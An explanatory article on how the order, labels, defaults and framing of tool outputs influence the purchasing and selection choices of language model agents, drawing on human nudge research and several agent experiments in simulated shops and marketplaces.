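# How the presentation of tool outputs steers the decisions of language model agents

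## What is presentation, and when should an agent ignore it?

A language model agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading what they return. The tools can be search engines, shop catalogues, booking systems, databases or a web browser. Tool output is whatever a tool returns to the agent, whether text, structured data or a screenshot. Presentation means the features of that output that can vary without changing the facts that matter to the decision, such as the order of the options, their wording and labels, and the overall format.

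Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied how presentation affects human decisions. They call the arrangement and description of options choice architecture, and researchers who study agents have adopted the term. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested agents in a simulated grocery shop, using six models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found that a default and a social-influence cue each changed what the agents bought. The agents were not necessarily wrong to respond, because some labels are worth heeding. Most of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling which labels those are.

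### The agent loop

A user makes a request in ordinary language. The model has a list of the available tools, with their names, descriptions and parameters, and writes a call that names one tool and gives the values to pass to it. Software outside the model runs the call and appends the result to the text the model works from. The model then produces its next action from all of that text. The action may be another call, a purchase or an answer to the user, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops calling tools.

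Agents that operate graphical interfaces follow the same cycle with different inputs. Halimeh and colleagues describe an agent that perceives the screen through rendered pixels and the page's underlying structure, plans over several steps, and commits to a choice by acting on the user's behalf.

There is no neutral way to present a tool's output, because a list always has a first item and a refund rule always has some wording. A model may have learned in training that a certain airline has a poor record with luggage, but it cannot have learned this morning's fares, and the returned text is usually its only source for them. A person on a travel site can remember last year's price or ask a friend who flew the route, but an agent can look elsewhere only by making another tool call, if it has a suitable tool.

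### One flight search, four changes

Suppose that a user asks an agent to book a flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen on 12 March, arriving before six in the evening, at a sensible price and preferably without a stop. The agent calls a flight search tool, which returns three flights in JSON, a common text format for structured data. (The flights and fares are invented.)

```json
[
  {"id": "A", "depart": "07:10", "arrive": "13:50", "stops": 1,
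   "price_eur": 164, "refund": "You get back 80% of the fare if you cancel"},
  {"id": "B", "depart": "09:40", "arrive": "14:25", "stops": 0,
   "price_eur": 212, "refund": "You get back 80% of the fare if you cancel"},
  {"id": "C", "depart": "12:30", "arrive": "17:15", "stops": 0,
   "price_eur": 189, "refund": "You get back 80% of the fare if you cancel"}
]
```

No flight is best on every count. Flight A is the cheapest but has a stop. Flight C avoids the stop and costs 25 euros more. Flight B costs 23 euros more than C and lands almost three hours earlier. Suppose the agent picks C. The tool's designer then keeps the flights the same and changes one thing at a time about how they are presented.

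The simplest change is to reorder the list. The designer moves B to the top and leaves every field unchanged. If this makes the agent more likely to choose B, the increase is a position effect, a change caused only by an option's place in a list or on a page.

Next, the designer restores the original order and adds a field to B, `"recommended": true`. B now has greater salience, meaning that it stands out, because the other flights have no such field. A label or sentence like this is a cue. If the booking tool also books B whenever the agent fails to name another flight, B has become a default, the option that takes effect unless the chooser declines it. Many real interfaces make cues and defaults hard to tell apart, because a preselected option usually also looks recommended.

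A former price works differently, through anchoring, which is the pull of an earlier or irrelevant value on a later estimate or choice. Suppose the designer adds `"was_eur": 289` to B, the JSON counterpart of a struck-out price on a web page. B still costs 212 euros and is still more expensive than C, but 212 looks like a bargain beside 289.

Last, the designer leaves B unchanged and rewrites the refund rule for C as "You lose 20% of the fare if you cancel". On a fare of 189 euros, the traveller gets back 151.20 euros under either wording. If the agent now no longer chooses C, it has shown a framing effect, which is a change in choice caused by describing equivalent facts differently, here as a loss instead of a gain.

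### What the human experiments found

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the classic experiments on anchoring and framing. To test anchoring, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). Participants then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

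Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an agent reading a list. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 in the group that saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 in the group that saw them in descending order. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think people multiply the first few numbers, then adjust upwards from that partial result and stop too soon, so the order of the numbers determines the anchor.

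The best-known test of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. 72 percent preferred the certain programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent preferred it when it was described as 400 people dying.

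Their explanation is prospect theory, in which a prospect that yields outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q has the value π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y). Here v is the subjective value of an outcome, and π is the weight a person gives to a probability. People measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets, and v flattens in both directions as the amounts grow. Saving 200 people is therefore worth more than a third of saving 600, which favours the safe programme. Likewise, 400 deaths weigh more than two thirds as much as 600 deaths, which favours the gamble. If v and π were straight lines, the frame would not change the order of preference.

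Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied findings like these to policy in their book *Nudge* (2008). Halimeh and colleagues restate their definition of a nudge as a subtle change in the presentation of options that predictably influences behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly altering economic incentives. Marking flight B as recommended would be a nudge, but cutting its fare by 40 euros or deleting flight C from the results would not.

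### How large nudge effects are in people

To say that agents are more suggestible than people, we need an estimate of how suggestible people are, and that estimate is disputed. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and reported an average effect of d = 0.43 (0.45 in an earlier version), which is small to medium by the usual conventions. Here, d is the difference between the nudged and un-nudged groups in standard deviations.

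Two replies appeared in the same journal within months. Both argued that publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than others, had inflated the average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several statistical models of that bias and got 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. The Bayes factor for the combined sample, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was 0.95. The data therefore favoured neither, which is a weaker finding than the title may suggest. They also found that effects varied in nearly every category, and concluded that some nudges might work even where the average was zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three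 other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still thought it reasonable to expect large and consistent effects from defaults.

Statistical corrections can only estimate what the missing studies found. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, relied less on such estimates because they obtained every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which are teams that test such interventions for government. The 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. Nudges in these trials raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the remainder to differences between the nudges themselves. This is the most solid evidence in the dispute,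 and it supports a real average effect about a sixth the size of the one in the journals.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the near-zero averages for assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Ninety-one percent of the published estimates are positive, and a symmetric curve centred near zero can fit them only if a great many negative results went unpublished. A lopsided curve, with most nudges doing little and a few doing a lot, would fit as well without requiring those missing results. The same analysis, restricted to positive results, gives an average of 0.37, with a wide interval from 0.14 to 0.60. With that restriction, the analysis answers a narrower question than the one Mertens and colleagues asked, but the criticism of the symmetry assumption still holds.

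The reanalysis also traced the largest effect in the set, a d of 3.08, to a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many diners cleared their plates, so the amount they ate varied little, and dividing by the small standard deviation inflated the effect. Measuring the calories of the whole meal would have reduced it to about 0.80. It is also unclear whether serving a larger portion counts as a nudge.

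Pooling meta-analyses has not settled the question. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of affect and self-regulation, reports a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering roughly 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to 0.004 after a correction for the inflated results of small studies, though this correction can overshoot. Nearly all the variation between the underlying results reflected real differences rather than chance.

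The effect of a nudge on people depends on its type, so there is no single human effect size to compare an agent with. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an effect of 0.58 for defaults and 0.27 for highlighting information, though the estimate for defaults draws on only 14 estimates and has an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. A fair comparison gives people and models the same task with the same nudge, which few experiments do.

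### Invariance as the standard

These effects can be called errors because they violate a principle that Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They list it among four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Theorists had challenged some of the others, but they write that everyone had accepted invariance, usually without stating it.

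People, including experts, still choose differently when the same facts are presented differently. When respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer, 18 percent favoured radiation if they were given survival rates, and 44 percent if they were given the same statistics as death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

Inconsistency can do harm by itself, as an example from Tversky and Kahneman shows. They asked people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Of the respondents, 73 percent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Combined, those choices give a 25 percent chance to win $240 and a 75 percent chance to lose $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 percent chance to win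 $250 and a 75 percent chance to lose $750, which is better whatever happens. Only 3 percent chose that pair, but when respondents saw the totals already worked out, all of them chose it.

They argue that invariance would hold if people first translated every description into one standard form. For the flights, that would mean converting each refund rule into the number of euros returned on cancellation before comparing them. People do not do this spontaneously when they choose. We would need to test whether a language model does.

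For an agent, the standard is justified by the user's interest. The traveller to Copenhagen wants a certain combination of price, time and comfort, and doesn't care which flight the server listed first, so if the facts are the same, the best flight for that traveller is the same.

### Where invariance stops

Tversky and Kahneman apply invariance only to descriptions that the decision maker would "on reflection" regard as descriptions of the same problem. Two phrasings of one refund rule meet this condition, but a list with and without a best-seller label may not, because the label could add a fact about the options.

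Presentation often carries useful information. A search engine normally puts its best match at the top, so an agent facing two hundred results is right to begin there. An honest best-seller label reflects the choices of many buyers, some of whom had used the product before. A default may be sound advice from someone who knows more than the agent.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) gives an example of the last possibility, although its title suggests the opposite. It tested eight models on a game in which each of several baskets held hidden quantities of prizes worth different numbers of points. Players lost 2 points for each quantity they uncovered. In half the games, they could first accept or decline a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total, regardless of their point values. Random choice earns 150 points and optimal play about 184.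 When the default was offered, human players' average score rose from about 161 to 175, GPT-4o's from 163 to almost 180, and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to almost 180. The models relied on the default more than people did, and this improved their scores.

Following the default helped for two reasons that may not hold elsewhere. First, the experimenters had computed the default from quantities that the player could not see without paying, so it gave the player new information. An agent that had already uncovered every cell would have learned nothing from it. Second, the rule they used roughly matched the player's interest. The default basket was the best one when all prizes had equal value, but it was a less reliable guide when one prize was worth far more than the rest.

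In general, a cue should change an agent's opinion according to the ratio between the chance of seeing it on the best option and the chance of seeing it on another. Suppose the three flights seem equally likely to be the best for the traveller, and the site puts its "recommended" mark on the best flight 60 percent of the time and on each of the other two 20 percent of the time. The ratio is three, and a mark on flight B raises the probability that it is the best from one third to 60 percent. If the site assigns the mark at random, the ratio is one and the probability should not change. Even if the calculation is good, the probability should also stay the same when the site calculates the mark from price, stops and arrival time, which the agent has already read.

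### Three cases

It helps to sort presentation by what it can tell the chooser and by who arranged it.

Some presentation carries no information, such as the order of flights listed randomly or alphabetically, or the choice between "get back 80%" and "lose 20%". Invariance applies in full here, so an agent whose choice changes with the presentation has made a mistake. The one exception is a tie. If two flights are equally good for the traveller, picking whichever is listed first does the traveller no harm, though it may disadvantage the airline listed second.

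Other presentation carries some information, such as a relevance ranking or a default that a competent adviser chose. An agent that ignores it discards evidence, but an agent also errs if it follows the presentation regardless of price or lets it override the request. If the traveller had asked for the cheapest nonstop flight, the answer would be C, even if the tool recommended B.

Sometimes whoever chooses the presentation has interests that differ from the user's. A site may recommend whichever flight pays it the highest commission. Where commissions rise with fares, the recommendation could even be evidence against the flight for a traveller who cares about price. Cues can still be true despite a conflict of interest, since sellers do have real best-sellers and a platform may want its customers to come back. But if the seller would have shown the same label on a worse product, the label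 is no evidence of quality.

The label `"recommended": true` looks the same in the returned data whether a random number generator, a careful travel editor or a commission table put it there. An interface built for software may also omit the "sponsored" notice that a human visitor would see. The agent has to judge the label by what it knows about the source, which is often very little.

The same difficulty affects the experiments. A researcher who puts a best-seller label on a random product knows that the label means nothing, but the agent cannot know this, and such labels often mean something in real shops. If the agent then buys the labelled product, the researcher has measured the label's influence but has not shown that the agent made an error. To show an error, the researcher needs a change that could not inform anybody, a case where the agent gives up more for the cue than it could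 be worth, or user instructions that already settle the choice. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune met the first condition because the participants watched it spin and could see that its number had no bearing on the question.

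## Does the order of results change what an agent picks?

Order is the easiest part of a tool's output to test, because researchers can shuffle a list without changing its facts. In experiments from 2025, shuffling a page of products changed what agents bought, often by a lot. The positions agents favoured differed between models, and sometimes between formats for the same model.

### The ACES shop

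The most detailed measurements come from a mock online shop called ACES, the Agentic e-Commerce Simulator. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used it to test Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The shop displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot of the page, compares the products and puts one in the cart. It cannot open a product's own page, so it sees only the information in the grid. Its instructions are to choose something that would suit a typical person, for a shopper with no particular requirements.

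Allouah and colleagues took eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 scenarios per category. In every scenario they shuffled the products and redrew the prices, ratings and review counts at random around their original values. About two thirds of the new prices fell between 26 percent below the original and 35 percent above it. The researchers also tagged one to four products as "Sponsored" and one as "Overall Pick", and added a notice to one that only a few were left.

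Each product's position was random, so good products were no more likely than bad ones to be in the top row. If the agents bought more from the top row, they did so because of its position.

### The conditional logit model

Each scenario changes many things at once, so comparing raw purchase counts would waste most of the data. Allouah and colleagues instead fitted a conditional logit, a standard model in economics for a choice among several alternatives. It gives each product a score, called its utility, in each scenario:

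```
U = β_row + β_column + β_tags
    + β_price · ln(price) + β_rating · rating + β_reviews · ln(reviews)
    + θ + ε
```

The row and column terms are the position effects, measured relative to the bottom row and the fourth column, whose values are fixed at zero. The tag term adds one coefficient for each tag the product carries. Price and review count enter as logarithms, so a 10 percent price rise has the same effect in the model for toothpaste as for washing machines. The term θ is a constant for each product that captures how its brand or description affects the agent's choice in every scenario. The last term, ε, is random noise.

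If the noise follows a particular distribution (the Type I extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing product j has a simple form. Writing V for the utility without its noise term, it is

```
P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + ... + exp(V_8)]
```

Only differences in V affect the choice. A coefficient of 1 multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by e, about 2.7, and a coefficient of 0 leaves them unchanged.

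Based on its position coefficients, GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left of eight otherwise identical products 37 percent of the time and the bottom-right one 4 percent of the time. Without position effects, it would pick each 12.5 percent of the time. The coefficient was 1.045 for the top row and 1.122 for the first column, and those for the second and third columns were within 0.02 of zero. A product's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(V), where V is the sum of its position coefficients. For the top-left product, V is 2.167 and exp(V) is 8.73. The value of exp(V) is about 2.8 or 2.9 for each of the other three products in the top row, 3.07 for the bottom-left one and about 1 for each of the remaining three. The total is 23.4, and 8.73 is 37 percent of that.

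The same arithmetic for all three models, using the coefficients from August 2025, gives these shares for identical products, in percent:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| | Bottom | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 |
| | Bottom | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
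| | Bottom | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 chose the top-left corner most often, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose it less often than average and favoured the two middle columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose from the right. A seller who paid for the top-left slot would have done very well with GPT-4.1 and gained almost nothing from the other two.

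These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The model adds row and column effects together, so it cannot represent a corner that has an effect of its own. It also assumes that a product which gains share takes it from all the others in proportion, although a cheap stapler probably takes more from other cheap staplers. The coefficients also pool eight categories. The 37 percent figure is therefore an estimate rather than a count of purchases, but the finding that position matters does not depend on these assumptions because it rests on the shuffling.

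### What a position is worth

The coefficients can also express a position effect as an equivalent price increase. If a product moves to a better position, its seller can multiply the price by exp(−β_position / β_price) before the gain in utility is used up. The agent is then as likely to pick the product as an otherwise matched one in the worse position at the old price.

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of 113 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An extra tenth of a star in the average rating offset increases of 35, 67 and 28 percent respectively. The 113 and 91 percent figures need some caution, because few products in the experiment had their prices doubled and the formula extrapolates from smaller changes. For a product with a small share of sales, a 1 percent price increase still reduced sales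 by about 1.6 to 2.2 percent. Allouah and colleagues compare this to estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands.

### Updates

A model's preferred position can change when its developer updates it. Allouah and colleagues began with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google then replaced with the official release. In runs that shuffled only the positions, the top-row coefficient went from −0.071 to 0.586. The preview was slightly less likely to buy a product in the top row, while in the release the top row raised a product's odds of being bought by 80 percent. The best-selling lamp and the best-selling toilet paper both changed with the update, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing in the shop was different.

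A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. When the team repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row coefficient had risen from 0.344 to 0.659, while the coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed.

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and presented the results in an undated poster with the same title as the paper, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Position effects again differed between models. The poster gives no coefficients, so it is unclear whether the effects grew or shrank with the newer generation.

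### A plain list has the same problem

To test whether position effects came from the way models process images, Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a JSON list of the eight products. The effects persisted. Compared with eighth place, first place multiplied a product's odds of being picked by 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 2.9 for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place, which doubled the odds.

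Claude Sonnet 4's position preference changed with the format, so a designer could not measure it once and correct for it everywhere. It tended to avoid the first column on the web page but strongly preferred the first item in the list. GPT-4.1 favoured the first item in both formats, but that item's advantage over the last was about three times as large on the page as in the list.

### Inference or error?

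Favouring the top row could be sensible, because real shops usually put popular or relevant products first and nothing in the prompt revealed that the order was random. The same reasoning could justify favouring the first item in a list. It is much harder to justify Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the two middle columns or Gemini's for third place this way, because no shop is known to keep its best products there. This reasoning also doesn't explain why three models given the same page favoured different positions.

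Another test of the defence added an instruction to the prompt, "Do not be influenced by the position of the product", and listed what the agent should consider instead. An agent that had been treating position as evidence should then have stopped. Claude Sonnet 4's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, so the top row still multiplied a product's odds by 2.8, compared with 3.5 before. GPT-4.1's hardly changed (1.076 to 0.977). Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell most, from 0.659 to 0.420, but its preference for the third column grew. With the JSON list, the instruction left Claude's preference for first place almost unchanged and weakened GPT-4.1's, from odds of 2.9 to 2.1.

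The instruction probably reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the top row on the web page, but not nearly enough. Allouah and colleagues describe the changes as statistically insignificant, but their reported standard errors imply that the drop in the top-row coefficient is more than three times its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that said the user was price sensitive worked better. The price coefficient roughly tripled for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and grew almost sixfold for GPT-4.1, while the top-row coefficients for Claude and GPT-4.1 fell to about 0.6. Using the formula above and the September coefficients, the value of the top row fell from about 105 percent of the price to 11 percent for Claude, and from 97 percent to 7 percent for GPT-4.1. Gemini's preference for the top row became a slight preference for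 the bottom row.

Position may influence the choice mainly when the user's wishes don't settle it. When the user states no preference, several of the eight products look about equally good, and small influences can decide between them. A clear criterion gives the agent a better basis for choosing. The ACES results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the researchers never tested the price sentence without the instruction to ignore position.

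In a separate set of tests, Allouah and colleagues made the eight listings identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated, so there was only one right answer. With a 1 percent discount, GPT-4o missed the cheaper listing in 26 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher than the rest, however, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 29 percent of trials and GPT-4o in 72 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes. Errors fell as the differences grew, and with a 10 percent discount GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper listing about 1 percent of the time.

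The models' written explanations for these failures varied, and they may not reflect the actual causes. Sometimes a model described all eight products as identical. Other times it named the better listing but bought another without giving a reason, or dismissed the low price as a display error or an outdated listing. Some models preferred what they called the standard price. Suspicion of unusual prices made the user pay more for the same product here, though it can be reasonable in a real shop.

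When the prompt named a budget, brand or colour that only one product matched, the three main models made no errors, except that Claude Sonnet 4 picked the wrong colour in about 4 percent of trials.

### Sponsored, endorsed and scarce

The ACES scenarios also assigned tags at random, which makes it possible to compare the pull of a tag with the pull of a position. The coefficients for the web page were:

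| Tag | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Overall Pick | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Only a few left | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |

A product that the agent would buy 10 percent of the time without a tag has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" tag multiplies those odds by exp(1.897), or 6.67, to give 0.741, which is a probability of 0.741/1.741, or 43 percent. The same tag raises the probability to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20 percent with GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" tag lowers it from 10 percent to between 8 and 9 percent with all three models. The scarcity notice reliably lowered sales only with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its effect with the other two models could not be distinguished from zero.

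The platform's endorsement raised a result's chance of being picked somewhat less than a move to the top row did for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but far more than that move did for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The endorsement had a stronger effect in the JSON list, where it raised a product's chance of being bought from 10 percent to 58 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 56 percent with GPT-4.1 and 73 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In JSON the tag is a true-or-false field as plain as the price, whereas on a page the agent has to notice a small badge. The penalty for sponsorship also grew for GPT-4.1, which bought a product with the same 10 percent starting chance only 2 percent of the time if it was sponsored. Advertising can still work on these agents, because sponsors normally buy a better position and these estimates hold position fixed. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving to the top row would outweigh the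 effect of the sponsored tag many times over.

### First come, first served

Order can also mean the sequence in which offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where agents deal with each other instead of reading a page. Assistant agents act for customers, and service agents act for businesses, which are Mexican restaurants and building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, writes to some of them, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

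The benefit to a customer is U = V × F − P, where P is the price paid. V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business supplies every item and amenity requested and 0 if anything is missing. Each assistant had instructions to maximise U by finding the cheapest business that met every requirement.

Bansal and colleagues found what they call a severe first-proposal bias in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replying early gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times larger than making a better offer did.

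In an invented example, a customer wants tacos and outdoor seating. The tacos cost 12 dollars on average, so V is 24. One restaurant replies immediately and asks for 15 dollars, and another replies a little later and asks for 10. Both have outdoor seating. If the customer accepts the first proposal, the benefit is 9 dollars instead of 14. If the faster restaurant had no outdoor seating, F would be 0 and the customer would lose 15 dollars.

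People also accept the first decent offer, which is often reasonable because waiting and comparing take time. That reason is weak here because the formula has no penalty for waiting and the agent was told to find the lowest price. Unlike a shopper's guess about the top row, preferring whoever answers first serves no goal the user gave the agent.

If agents accept whichever offer arrives first, businesses also have a reason to compete on response speed. A restaurant can win customers by cutting its price or adding outdoor seating, but running a faster server costs less than either. A rival with better food at a lower price would then lose the sale before the agent saw its offer. An agent that stops at the first proposal removes the pressure that buyers in an ordinary market put on sellers by comparing them.

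Giving agents more search results did not improve outcomes for customers. Bansal and colleagues increased the number of businesses that a search returned from 3 to 100, and customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, and that did not improve its results. When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome.

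Bansal and colleagues suspect that the first-proposal bias contributes to the decline. They hypothesize that a longer list leads agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, one of those businesses is then more likely to answer first, and the agent accepts its proposal. They also raise the simpler possibility that long lists confuse some models.

### When agents' choices set the order

ACES listed items in random order, but many real services rank them by popularity. If the customers are agents, one agent's choice moves an item up the list that the next agent reads. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands in several parallel online markets.

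Hashemi and colleagues generated titles and lyrics, but no audio, for 48 new songs and tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had an invented persona with favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, picked exactly four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. The researchers then added those recommendations to the running totals before the next agent began.

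For each model they created separate populations, or worlds, under three conditions:

- In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order and learned nothing about what others had chosen.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents each, every title came with its number of recommendations so far, still in random order.
- In another eight worlds of the same size, agents saw the numbers and the titles were sorted by them, with the most recommended song first.

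The independent world shows how much the agents like each song on their own. Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each of the other worlds departed from it. The divergence multiplies each song's share of recommendations in that world by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the song's share in the independent world, then adds up the results. It is zero if the shares are the same in both worlds.

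Seeing the recommendation numbers moved every model's choices away from its independent judgement. Sorting the songs by those numbers increased this shift in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 65 percent on average. This result bears most directly on order because the agents could already read the number beside each title, so sorting the list told them nothing new about the songs. Position alone may not explain the difference, however, because the prompt for the sorted lists also said that they were sorted by recommendations.

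Sorting creates a feedback loop because each agent picks only four songs to read and can recommend only songs it has read. A song that happens to appeal to the first few agents gets a higher number and moves up, so more of the next agents read it. A better song further down may never be read. When songs were sorted this way, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did, for all 13 models. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four weakened the effect but did not remove it. Order can also influence what an agent reads in other settings, such as a folder of documents.

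Small early accidents can grow in this way, so parallel worlds with the same songs ended up with different hits. The eight models without extended reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in the Music Lab. The five reasoning models were on average only modestly less predictable than people, and when the songs were sorted, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to stay closer to their independent choices.

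People recovered from a bad start more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half did. For the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when the list was sorted. The match might have improved in longer runs.

In the independent condition, order affected people more than it affected language models. The songs were listed in random order with no numbers shown, so any preference for early titles came from position alone. Most of the models picked about equally often from all 48 places, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for titles near the top. People showed a much stronger preference, which Hashemi and colleagues attribute to the effort of going through 48 songs, since a model can read the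 whole list at once. They add that some of the apparent herding among people may have been a position effect. If so, the gap between people and models in their response to popularity is larger than it looks.

This seems to conflict with ACES, which found large position effects in a list of only eight products. Hashemi and colleagues tested none of the three models whose position effects Allouah and colleagues measured. The tasks also differed. The music agents had favourite genres and could choose four titles, while the shopping agents had no stated preferences and could choose one product. The effect of the price-sensitive prompt in ACES suggests that having a preference matters, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

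The comparison with people is also inexact, because the Music Lab's participants listened to real recordings, sampled as many songs as they liked, and saw a grid instead of a list when the order was random. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human experiment is needed before anyone can attribute the differences to the models themselves.

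## How does presentation affect what an agent reads before deciding?

The ACES shop put every fact about its eight products on one page. A search tool usually returns less information about each result. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, a guide for developers who connect data sources to ChatGPT, calls for a search tool and a fetch tool. The search tool returns each result's identifier, title and web address, and the fetch tool returns the full text of one document. OpenAI's web search documentation also lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions.

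An agent with such tools decides twice. It chooses which results to open on the strength of a title or a snippet (a short excerpt), and then it chooses an answer or a product on the strength of what it has read. If it only ever picks options it has opened, the probability that it picks option j is

```
P(picks j) = P(opens j) × P(picks j, given that it opened j)
```

Presentation can change either factor. Reading each document also uses up a tool call, much as players of the prize game gave up points to uncover each quantity.

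Opening the right document greatly improves accuracy. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, gave GPT-OSS-120B hard research questions and a fixed collection of documents. With only a search tool that returned titles and snippets, the model answered 44 percent correctly. Adding a tool for opening documents raised this to 56 percent, and adding another for finding text within them raised it to 62 percent. With all three tools, the model was right 62 percent of the time when a document with the needed evidence had appeared in its search results, and 87 percent when it had opened one. Some of that gap may reflect easier questions, since the model chose what to open.

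### A product moves to a sponsored slot

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, measured whether agents in a simulated shop visited a product's page and whether they bought it. The researchers moved a product that was not the best match for the user's request from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top of the results, without changing the catalogue or the product's attributes. Agents visited the product's page in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 after it. They bought the product in none of the 60 runs before the move and in 48 of the 60 after it.

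Most of the slot's effect was on the second factor, the chance of buying the product after opening its page. None of the 45 earlier visits led to a purchase, so more visits alone should have left purchases near zero. But the chance of buying also depends on what else the agent has read. Li, Epperson and colleagues found that agents tend to stop after comparing a few acceptable options, so they may never see a better product. An apparent effect on choice can therefore come partly from a change in which rival products the agent inspects.

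A shop can also influence the comparison by leaving a relevant fact off the results page. In another test, that page showed the price of each product's basic version, and the agent had to open the product's own page to see the price of the version the user needed. GPT-5.6 Terra, run at low reasoning effort, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs. In all 35, it bought the product whose price the results page had understated.

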